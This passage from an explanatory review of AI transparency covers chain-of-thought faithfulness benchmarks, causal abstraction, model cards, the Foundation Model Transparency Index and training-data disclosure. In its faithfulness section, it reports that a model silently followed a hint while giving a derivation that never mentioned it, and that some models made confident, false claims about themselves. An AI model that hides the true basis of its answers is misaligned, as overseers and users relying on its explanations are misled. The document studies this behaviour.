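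Sousa and colleagues also used a judge model, whose scores had a correlation of 0.49 with those of individual raters. They conclude that the judge performs as well as anyone can expect, because agreement between people limits how well any rater can do. This would follow only if people's opinions were the only standard for a correct score. A thermometer, for example, can measure a room's temperature accurately even when people's guesses disagree.

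Conversely, raters can agree and be wrong. Two experts who both treat every skipped step as a sign of unfaithfulness will agree perfectly, whatever the models did. Agreement would be especially misleading in an example from Angdembay and colleagues. The language model Llama 3.1 8B answered an algebra question with option E, but when a hint suggested B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. Two people who read only the derivation would probably both call it faithful.

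### Automatic detectors compared with the experts

Shen and colleagues used their labels to evaluate eleven automatic detectors of unfaithfulness. The table shows each detector's F1 score, averaged over the four subjects. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the texts that the experts called unfaithful and raises few false alarms. Three of the detectors need the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could not use them on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

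| Detector | What it uses | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Nothing | 40 | 25 |
| Perplexity | How predictable the text is | 37 | – |
| Adding mistakes | Effect of a corrupted step on the answer | 52 | 38 |
| Option shuffling | Effect of reordering the options | 38 | 30 |
| Removing steps | Effect of deleting steps | 37 | 35 |
| Early answering | Effect of cutting the text short | 45 | 37 |
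| Paraphrasing | Effect of rewording the text | 39 | 40 |
| Answer tracing | Probabilities of the answer | 47 | – |
| Information gain | What the text adds about the answer | 38 | – |
| Step judge | A judge model's view of each step | 64 | 45 |
| Faithfulness judge | A judge model's view of the whole text | 72 | 52 |

The judge models' verdicts clearly came closest to the experts'. This does not show that the models are best at detecting unfaithfulness, because their task, reading a text and looking for flaws, was much the same as the experts'. The instructions that Shen and colleagues publish for a judge model also define unfaithfulness in almost the same terms as the experts' instructions.

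Both judges scored lower on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Shen and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more persuasive but misleading reasoning. Part of the drop probably arises because the experts found fewer unfaithful texts from these two models, and F1 tends to fall when there are fewer cases to find. The F1 score for random guessing also fell, from 40 to 25.

### Unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers

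Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the released labels in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and found that they depend heavily on whether the model answered correctly. The experts called 45% of the texts with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. As a result, 69% of all the unfaithful texts ended in a wrong answer. (The counts in Shen and colleagues' paper, from a slightly smaller set, put this share at 52%.)

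Angdembay and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfaithful text higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Scoring texts only by whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.70, and none of the automatic metrics did better. A judge model that did not have the correct answers reached 0.78.

The researchers also analysed right and wrong answers separately. For right answers, the better metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67, although two of these worked only when the researchers reversed their meaning, counting a supposedly faithful score as unfaithful. The judge scored 0.83. For wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance, and the judge scored 0.68.

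Models may really give more unfaithful accounts when they are wrong. The experts may also have judged reasoning more harshly when they knew it had led to a wrong answer, and Angdembay and colleagues consider it plausible that the experts could see which answers were correct. If knowing the correct answer influenced the experts' judgements of how the model reasoned, their labels have the same problem that made Jacovi and Goldberg reject gold labels.

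To get labels without annotators, Angdembay and colleagues gave a model hints at the right answers to questions it had answered wrongly. They compared reasoning in which the model followed a hint without mentioning it to reasoning from questions it had answered correctly without a hint. The step-removal metric again ranked the two groups the wrong way round, as it had with the experts' labels, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. So the experts' bias probably does not fully explain the metric's failure.

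But these labels also have problems. When the researchers asked the same questions again without the hint, the models got 59% right, so many of the switches may have been due to chance. The comparison texts also came from questions the model could already solve, where deleting a step is less likely to change the answer.

There is some evidence that the experts noticed more than poor writing. For Llama's wrong answers, a simple classifier predicted the experts' labels from the model's internal activations with an AUROC of 0.67, while a classifier that used only the text did no better than chance. Angdembay and colleagues did not find the same for Qwen, and a correlation with internal activations does not show that the labels are correct.

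### Predicting instead of rating

Researchers can also involve people without asking for their opinion of an explanation. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. A text explanation makes no decisions, so researchers compare the participant's predictions with the model's outputs instead. A participant could find the explanation absurd and still predict correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing approaches to faithfulness.

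Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that many explanations make the task trivial because they reveal the output. LIME, for example, reports the probability that the model gave to its prediction. Even Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map could reveal the output. It highlights punctuation marks when the model is wrong, so if the model answers yes-or-no questions, a participant who knows the right answer can work out that the model gave the other one. Hase and Bansal therefore also show participants a changed input and ask them to predict the model's output for it. The heat map would not help with this, because it contains no information about how the model responds to changes.

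Participants may also give their own opinion instead of predicting the model's answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants to predict a robot's answer and not to give their own view of the correct one. A participant who ignored this instruction would still do well whenever the model was right, so researchers need to compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

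Predictions also depend on whether the participant understands the explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats this as an advantage because simulation can provide evidence of both faithfulness and intelligibility. It argues that both are difficult to establish without testing people, which is nearly the opposite of Jacovi and Goldberg's position. But a low score does not show whether the explanation lacks faithfulness or intelligibility. A list of the exact weights in a logistic regression would be a faithful explanation, but many applicants could not use it.

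In several recent studies, including Mayne and colleagues' work on Normalized Simulatability Gain, a language model makes the predictions instead of a person. This is cheaper, and a model may be less easily impressed by good writing. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model rewrote an explanation method's top-ranked evidence as more fluent text. These explanations improved predictions only slightly, while plain sentences built from a template helped considerably more. However, a test with a model as the observer doesn't show whether people can use the explanation.

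The choice of observer can also reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to explain themselves and gave the explanations to five observer models of different strengths. The explanations improved the weaker observers' predictions but made the stronger observers' predictions worse. The trained models often made specific, confident claims about what would change their answers, and many were wrong. The weaker observers presumably had more to gain from any information, even if some of it was false.

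Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and a model, so it does not depend on who reads the explanation. Simulation can therefore provide evidence of faithfulness but cannot define it unless the definition specifies an observer.

### A definition that refers only to the network

One could try to define faithfulness without relying on readers' judgement. An explanation would describe an algorithm, and it would be faithful if the network carried out that algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network carries out a given algorithm.

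Suppose a bank's explanation describes an algorithm that works out whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income, then refuses her if they do or if she has missed payments. A researcher could test the explanation with two applicants who have missed no payments.

1. Anna's debts are 30% of her income. The algorithm and the network both accept her.
2. Beth's debts are 50% of her income. The algorithm and the network both refuse her.
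3. The researcher runs the algorithm on Anna again but replaces her value for "over the limit" with Beth's. The algorithm now refuses Anna.
4. The researcher runs the network on Anna again but replaces the part of its internal state that supposedly holds this value with the same part from Beth's run. If the network carries out the algorithm, it should now refuse Anna too.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

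The hard part is finding where the network holds the value, because networks usually spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore translate the internal state into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate the result back. If *h* is the internal state and *φ* is the translation, known as an alignment map, then:

*h*(new) = *φ*⁻¹(swap(*φ*(*h*(Anna)), *φ*(*h*(Beth))))

The swap replaces Anna's coordinates that stand for "over the limit" with Beth's and leaves the rest of Anna's unchanged. Researchers usually find *φ* by training it to produce as many matches as possible.

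*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of why translation is necessary. A network learned to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were the same within both pairs or different within both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they did find the steps after rotating the coordinates that describe the neurons' activity.

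Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. They connect this with an older philosophical problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if one can match a system's states to the steps of a computation too freely, the claim that the system performs that computation becomes trivial.

### Why someone has to restrict the translation

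Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for neural networks. If the alignment map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves the network's task counts as one that the network carries out. The proof rests on technical assumptions, mainly that the network's internal states preserve all information about the input and that, in each layer, every possible output has some state that leads to it.

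This is roughly because a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. If each internal state corresponds to only one input, the map can identify the two applicants in a swap, compute the algorithm's decision and put the network into a state that leads to that decision. The algorithm still has to give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. But the claim about the steps in between becomes trivial, and those steps are what a faithful explanation is supposed to get right. By this standard, a network that adds correctly would count as using the schoolbook method, whatever method it actually used.

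Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a complicated map, they matched even untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy. With the simpler linear maps, which allow only operations such as rotation, the match was close to perfect only after training.

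However, the complicated maps had low accuracy when the researchers trained them on one set of names and tested them on others. Requiring a map to work on new inputs would exclude some of the spurious matches. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction should guide the choice of translations. But someone still has to decide which new inputs the map should work on. Sutter and colleagues found no general principle for choosing between simple and complicated maps and recommend deciding case by case.

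*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that restricting researchers to simple maps is not enough either. Its example is a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Another direction in the model's internal state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A rotation can blend the neuron with that direction, so that swapping the gender appears to control the verb.

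Suppose, for example, that the unused gender value is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, and the number value is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The blended coordinate is their sum divided by √2, which is −4/√2 for "the man next to the counter" and 2/√2 for "the woman next to the counter". If a researcher copies the woman's blended value into the man's sentence and converts back to the original values, both rise by 3. The number value goes from −1 to +2, and the model continues the sentence with "are" instead of "is". The researcher could conclude that the model makes verbs plural after women, although it never uses gender to choose a verb.

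*Parasite Features* reports such false matches in real models too, in tests of grammar and two-digit addition that used linear maps. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A definition would also have to exclude links that exist only because the map combines unrelated parts of the model, and it is not easy to say in general when two parts are unrelated.

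Even a definition that mentions only the network therefore depends on people choosing which descriptions of the network to allow. This differs from the human judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude, because nobody has to find an explanation convincing. Once researchers have fixed the permitted maps and the range of inputs, their opinions have no effect on whether the network matches the algorithm. Some choices also suit a given purpose better than others. A refused applicant needs a description in terms of items in her file, which she can check and contest, while an engineer repairing the model may need the steps of the calculation. If two auditors tested the same letter against these different kinds of description, one could correctly call it faithful and the other unfaithful.

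## Documentation and how it is scored

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the model itself. It is simpler for the bank's risk officer to find out whether anyone tried the model on self-employed applicants, because the developer or supplier should know. She needs their answer in writing.

If transparency means documentation, a model is transparent when its developer has recorded the right facts about it accurately and made them available to the people who need them. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. In 2025, for example, Google was late in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5. This drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A late card may be complete and correct, but a bank that has already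 chosen its model can't use the card to make that choice.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, taking the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform and under what conditions. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and upkeep. Gebru and colleagues wanted the questions to make the creators think about their choices, and the answers to help others decide whether the data suited their purposes. A datasheet for old loan files might show, for instance, that the files cover only applicants whom the bank accepted, because nobody knows whether the others would have repaid.

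Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with the model card, a short document about a trained model. It covers what the model is for, how well it performs and where it should not be used. Their main concern was that a single accuracy figure can hide poor results for some groups, so a model card should report results for each relevant group separately. An invented card for the bank's loan model might contain these entries:

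| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, fine-tuned in March 2026 from a general-purpose language model |
| Intended use | Drafting assessments of personal loan applications for a loan officer to review; not for automatic decisions |
| Evaluation data | 4,000 loans from 2023, of which 300 went to self-employed people |
| Metric | Share of loans for which the model correctly predicted repayment or default |
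| Results | Employees 88%, self-employed 71% |
| Caveats | No tests on applicants who have lived in the country for less than a year |

The model is about 87% accurate across all 4,000 loans, but the risk officer needed the separate figures to see how accurate it is for self-employed applicants. Those figures also give a refused self-employed applicant a reason to be suspicious, but the applicant still can't tell whether the model made a mistake in their case or what it based its recommendation on.

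A system card covers a model and the safeguards around it, such as filters on what users can ask and rules on misuse. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models, and much of the content consists of safety tests. The wider scope is useful because people rarely deal with a model alone. If the bank's software removes any mention of religion before the model reads an application, a test of the model alone would be misleading about what happens to applicants.

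### Complete, accurate and useful documents

Auditors usually check documents for completeness because it is the easiest quality to count. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an audit of some 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers had filled in the training section most consistently. They had filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although a model's limitations are arguably what a bank most needs to know before using it.

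In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared far fewer cards with the requirements in ethics guidelines. They drew 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards and ten model cards. Five of the ten cards came from a group that those studies had praised, and five were for models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025.

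All ten cards covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Four of the five praised cards included a risk assessment, compared with two of the five popular ones. None of the ten explained how the developer protected the privacy of people in the data, although 17 of the 26 guidelines ask for this. The cards focused on capability and reliability and neglected explainability, fairness and users' autonomy. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the original template may partly explain this, because its guidance on ethical considerations is vague and comes at the end.

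Ten cards are too few to show how common these gaps are, and one researcher did most of the classification in each round. The method also records only whether a card addresses a requirement, so a superficial or false account of the risks counts the same as a thorough and true one.

Accuracy and usefulness need different checks. Suppose the supplier fine-tunes the loan model again and releases it as version 2.2 with the old results. The card is still complete, but its 71% figure describes the previous version, so checking accuracy requires evidence from outside the card. If the supplier replaces the figures with "performance may vary between groups", the card becomes accurate again but no longer gives the risk officer the one fact she was looking for. Usefulness depends on the reader, so no single list of headings can guarantee it.

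### Tying a document to the training run

Out-of-date figures are partly a record-keeping problem. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution for medical models. It extends the datasheet and the model card with clinical questions, such as which decisions the model must never make alone, and adds a provenance record, a log of every step from the raw data to the released model, with the people or programs responsible for each.

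The log identifies files by their hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one weight in a model will almost certainly produce a different code. For the loan model, the record could work like this:

1. The supplier cleans the loan files and logs the hash of the result.
2. It trains the model and logs the hash of the data, the version of the training code, the settings and the hash of the finished model.
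3. It tests the model and logs the model's hash again, along with the test data and the scores.
4. The model card gives the figure of 71% with a reference to the log entry for that test.
5. The bank calculates the hash of the model it received and compares it with the one in the test entry.

If the hashes match, the supplier tested the same model that it delivered. If they differ, the 71% was measured on a different version. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues recommend running such checks automatically whenever data or code changes. Hospitals cannot publish patients' notes, but they could publish the hashes, the log and summary statistics, and keep the rest for auditors.

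A matching hash proves only which file the supplier tested. It doesn't prove that the test was fair or that the supplier kept an honest log. The bank also needs the model file to calculate a hash, so a customer who can use the model only over the internet would have to rely on someone with access to the file.

Laitinen Imanov and colleagues also turn completeness into a number. Let *F* be the set of mandatory fields, and let *I* be 1 for each field that has an entry and a version stamp, and 0 for each that does not:

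completeness = (sum of *I* over all fields in *F*) ÷ (number of fields in *F*)

A card with 38 of 40 mandatory fields would score 0.95. They recommend releasing a medical model only at 1.00 and publishing a list of any missing fields, because a single missing field can matter more than the small drop in score.

The paper's own worked example shows what such a score can miss. It uses 498,000 artificial clinical notes, and the paper says the performance figures are placeholders. One check looks for leakage, which occurs when test notes closely resemble training notes and make a model look better than it is. The paper gives the same four rates (6.2%, 1.5%, 0.6% and 0.2%, for increasingly strict definitions of resemblance) for two different quantities. One table presents them as the share of training notes with a near-copy in the validation or test data, and another as the share of test notes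 that are too similar to other notes. The training set is more than four times the size of the test set, so the two shares are very unlikely to match at all four levels. The error does no harm in an illustration, but a completeness score would count both tables as filled in.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to score documentation is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. It scores developers of foundation models (large models that other organisations adapt for many purposes) rather than individual cards. It rates each company on its flagship model against 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 34 indicators on the resources behind a model, 30 on the model and its release, and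 36 on its use and consequences.

Each indicator has a name, a question, notes on what earns the point and an example of a sufficient answer. One indicator asks for the amount and type of the main hardware used for training. According to the *IBM Transparency Report*, a scored report from the index's home institution, Stanford CRFM, the developer must give the number of chips to at least one significant figure, not just the type. IBM received the point for answering that it had used 768 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta disclosed that training its model took 7.38 million hours of chip time on H100s, but it received no point because that total could come from a few thousand chips over several months or from many more chips over a shorter period.

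For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public sources, and an AI agent searched the same kinds of source in parallel. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found for an average of 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers checked all its findings.

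Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of 1,300 cases. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be roughly 0.75 if both researchers awarded points at the average rate of the initial scores, about 31%. The two methods that Young compared for classifying chains of thought reached a kappa of at most 0.42, so agreeing on whether a company has disclosed something seems much easier than agreeing on whether a model has given its reasons.

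Companies had a week to make an initial response to their scores, and many continued the discussion by email and in meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or added information for about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others.

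Effort clearly affects the scores, but Wan and colleagues found some evidence that the less cooperative companies were also less open in general. They looked at six indicators that writing a report should barely affect, because they depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the other companies averaged 3.5.

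### Whether transparency fell in 2025

The average score rose sharply after the first edition and then fell most of the way back:

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' reports, six by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

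In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, and AI21 Labs third with 66. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. Stanford's research centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the scoring. Readers can check the reasons for each point in the published reports.

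Much of the 2024 rise in scores came from the new method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but companies could now earn points by putting new information in their reports, and did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each. This made more information public, but the added points reflect what companies would disclose when asked, not what they had already published.

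The fall in 2025 needs more care, because both the companies and the indicators changed. Four companies were new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and they averaged only 21.5. Scores for eight of the nine companies that appeared in both editions were:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
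| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

(Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.) The ninth company, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than ten points. The nine companies therefore fell by an average of five or six points, compared with 17 for the whole index. The rest of the 17-point drop comes from which companies the researchers included.

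Even the smaller fall reflects changes to the indicators as well as changes in companies' behaviour. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers reworked the other 36. They made some stricter because earlier editions had rewarded useless disclosures. A developer could once get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, instead of all of them.

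The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing individual disclosures. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 had described how reviewers and automated classifiers found misuse, and how the company then warned, suspended or banned users. The card for the later o3 contained much less on the subject. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and even AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the energy it used for training. Mistral's fall is partly due to a change of product, since its 2024 flagship had public weights and its 2025 flagship did not.

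Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Several large developers, especially Meta and OpenAI, seem to have disclosed less in 2025, but the 17-point fall in the average score greatly overstates the change at a typical company.

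Some information may also have moved out of public view instead of disappearing. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. A regulator could then know more about a model while a bank deciding whether to use it knows less. The index would show only the decline in what the bank can learn, because it counts public information.

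Companies also defend some of their secrecy. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. The index gives no credit for this argument on its computing power indicator. Wan and colleagues accept that disclosure can conflict with security but think their indicator on protecting weights from theft requires little information that would help a thief. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough to earn that point, although they cited such risks elsewhere.

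### What the points reward

Critics could object that giving every indicator one point rewards paperwork. A developer gets one point for releasing its model's weights, which lets outsiders run and study the model, and the same credit for a change log, which all 13 companies publish. An organisation chart earns as much as an evaluation of the model's risks. DeepSeek scored 32 despite releasing its weights, while Writer scored 72 without doing so. Stanford HAI distinguishes openness, meaning public weights, from transparency, which depends on how much a company discloses about its practices.

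Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, attacked the first edition of the index within weeks of its release. About a year and a half later, he was an outside reviewer of the new indicators. Wan and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem by tightening indicators that had rewarded empty answers. They also publish results by topic so readers can apply their own priorities, and they hope a clear list of expectations will encourage companies to disclose more. These are good reasons to have many detailed indicators, but they don't justify weighting them equally.

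The choice of weights has a fairly small effect on the ranking. Wan and colleagues also report each company's percentage on 15 major topics, and averaging these gives a topic with four indicators as much weight as one with twelve. The top four companies stay in the same order (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Anthropic), while further down Amazon overtakes Google and Meta overtakes DeepSeek. Rankings on a single topic can differ more from the overall ranking. On risks, Anthropic and OpenAI both score 60% and Writer 40%, although Writer's total is about twice OpenAI's. The bank's risk officer would do better to read the scores on the topics she cares about than the total.

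IBM's report shows how a company can score well on a topic without disclosing much about it. IBM received four of the five points for usage data but published no figures on how much people use its models. It earned three of those points by stating that it has no access to such data, and the fourth by describing its policy on keeping and deleting data. Overall, at least a dozen of its points came from explaining that it did not do something, did not know something or could not share it. Such answers are informative, since a customer learns that IBM is not monitoring its prompts. But a score of 80% for usage data gives the impression that outsiders know a lot about how people use the model, when they know very little.

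Wan and colleagues note that nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples supplied with the indicators. Many of the answers contain facts that are hard to find elsewhere, even if IBM wrote them to score well. For example, IBM estimated that training one of its models took 757 megawatt-hours of electricity, and showed the calculation.

The index is weaker at checking whether answers are accurate. The researchers decide whether an answer meets an indicator's conditions, but they have no independent figures for checking matters such as a training budget. Some answers are visibly inconsistent. IBM reported training a model on 768 chips for 120 days and using 832,102 hours of chip time in total. Running continuously, 768 chips would reach that total in about 45 days. The training may have included long pauses, or the chips may have had other work, but IBM didn't explain the difference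 in its answers and still received the points.

The answers also describe different versions of the model. Wan and colleagues list Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but the report gives risk scores and an energy figure for Granite 3.0 and a speed test for Granite 3.1. The energy figure may still be relevant if the later versions built on the same training run. The risk scores are less likely to apply to Granite 3.3, because IBM uses minor version numbers for newly fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. A provenance record would show which version each figure belongs to.

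None of the 100 indicators measures whether a model's explanations are faithful, or whether anyone can interpret its inner workings. Two come close to measuring interpretability because they cover whether the weights are public and whether the architecture is described in detail, but the weights and description only give experts something to study. The indicator closest to explanations covers whether users can see the model's intermediate tokens, which include its chain of thought. According to Stanford CRFM's notes, a summary is enough, and a developer that shows neither the tokens nor a summary should explain why. The example of a sufficient answer comes from an imaginary company that withholds most of its model's reasoning from users to stop competitors from copying the model.

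IBM received this point because users of its newer models can display the reasoning text. It would have received the point even if that text routinely left out the real reasons for the model's answers.

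## Disclosure of training data and training procedure

Training disclosure is best defined by what the developer hands over, because the term covers everything from a one-page summary to many terabytes of text. A regulator who suspects that a bank's model learned prejudice from old loan decisions will get little help from a model card that describes the data only as "historical applications". She may need the names of the datasets, a sample of the files or all the files.

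Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish five levels of data disclosure. (This is a different Shen from the lead author of *FaithCoT-Bench*.)

| Level | What the developer hands over |
|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Facts about the data, such as their size, general sources and cleaning, and whether they include personal, copyrighted or AI-generated material |
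| 1b. Supply-chain information | How the developer got the data, including licences, vendors, people's consent and the pay of the workers who labelled them |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer to whether a given document is in the data |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, such as a sample |
| 2c. Full access | All the data from at least one stage of training or testing |

A higher level does not always include the lower ones. Someone with all the files can measure their size, look up any document and draw a sample. But the files don't show whether the people in them consented, or what the labellers earned, so those facts have to come from supply-chain information.

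### Whether the data include a given novel

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. Dataset information could rule this out but would rarely confirm it. If the developer truthfully states that it used no copyrighted text, her novel was not in the data, but a statement that the data include copyrighted books leaves open whether hers is one of them.

Supply-chain information can help a writer find out whether a model was trained on her book if it names a source she can check. For example, she could download a named public collection and search it. If her book isn't there, the developer may still have scraped it from a website where somebody had posted a copy.

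Membership access answers her question directly. Shen and colleagues consider it the minimum for protecting copyright, but they found no current policy that requires it.

Access to a subset of the training data could show a novelist that her book was included, but could hardly ever show that it was not. If the developer publishes a random 1% of its documents and stored her novel as one document, the novel has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample. If the developer instead cut the novel into 300 passages and sampled each independently at the same rate, the chance that at least one would appear is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

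A novelist with full access to the training data could search all of it, but she would still have to decide what counts as her novel. A search for identical runs of words would find a review that quotes two pages of it and miss a complete translation. This matters in practice because a US court has allowed authors who sued OpenAI to inspect its training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training might run only a simple text search.

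She could also try to make the model recite her book, but the result would not reliably show whether the model was trained on it. A model can retain a text without producing it on request. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues also showed in 2025 that a language model can complete a passage word for word even when none of the passage's word sequences were in its training data, apparently by assembling it from fragments.

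### Disclosure of the training procedure

The same data can produce very different models, depending on how the developer trains them. Disclosure of the training procedure covers the amount of computation, the stages of training, the use of human feedback and what the training rewarded. Each of these gives outsiders some idea of how the model will behave.

- **Computation** gives a rough idea of a model's general ability and of the energy its training used. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. This covers only one training run, and developers usually train many versions that they never release.
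- **The stages of training** show what each dataset was for. Developers usually begin with a huge body of general text and then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets. As *Tracing the Data Trail* points out, one developer may use a dataset in the first stage and another may use it for fine-tuning. Loan files that the supplier used for fine-tuning will probably affect the bank's model far more than the same files would if they were scattered among trillions of other tokens.
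- **Human feedback** usually consists of people's judgements about which of two answers is better. If the instructions told these people to prefer clear and confident explanations, an outsider should expect the model's explanations to be plausible, whether or not they are faithful.
- **The reward** is often the most informative item. A supplier could reward the model for agreeing with past loan officers or for predicting which borrowers repaid. With the first reward, the model would learn to copy the officers' prejudices. With the second it might not, even if the files were the same.

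A developer can also give some training examples more weight than others, for instance to make up for a shortage of self-employed borrowers in the data. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. They add that no transparency requirement covers such choices when made as part of the algorithm's design.

This is true of what the public can see, but probably not of what regulators can demand under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, a developer's technical documentation must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model "is designed to optimise for". It must also state how much computation, time and energy the training used. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also describe fine-tuning and alignment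 (training meant to make a model behave as intended) where applicable. Developers have to give this documentation only to the authorities, and only on request.

### Checking what a developer discloses

A disclosure of data can be wrong in two ways. The developer may list data that it didn't use, or leave out data that it did. Shen and colleagues call the corresponding qualities precision and recall:

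- precision = disclosed data that the developer used ÷ all data it disclosed
- recall = disclosed data that the developer used ÷ all data it used

Suppose a developer trained its model on 50 datasets and published a list of 40, but used only 38 of those listed. The list's precision is 38 ÷ 40 = 0.95 and its recall is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76.

An outsider has a reasonable chance of checking precision, because the 40 datasets are listed. One method compares the probability the model assigns to text from a listed dataset with the probability it assigns to similar text that it could not have been trained on. Models tend to assign higher probability to their training text.

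Recall is much harder to check because the outsider does not know that there were 50 datasets, and the 12 missing ones could be anything. If she suspects that a particular dataset was used and has a copy, she can use data attribution methods, which estimate how much given examples influenced a model. But these methods cannot identify datasets she hasn't thought to test.

Our novelist could prepare for this by hiding a unique sentence, known as a canary, in the online copies of her book. If tests later showed that a model had memorised the sentence, she would have strong evidence that the developer had trained the model on a copy. This only works if she plants the canary before training, and the developer might filter it out.

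A cryptographic method could deal with recall more generally. Before training, the developer would publish a hash of its full training data, like those in a provenance record, and later prove that every step of training used only that data. The proof would fail if the developer had trained on an undisclosed dataset. Such proofs are still in research, and Shen and colleagues note that they depend on exact copies, so one corrected typo in the novel would prevent a match.

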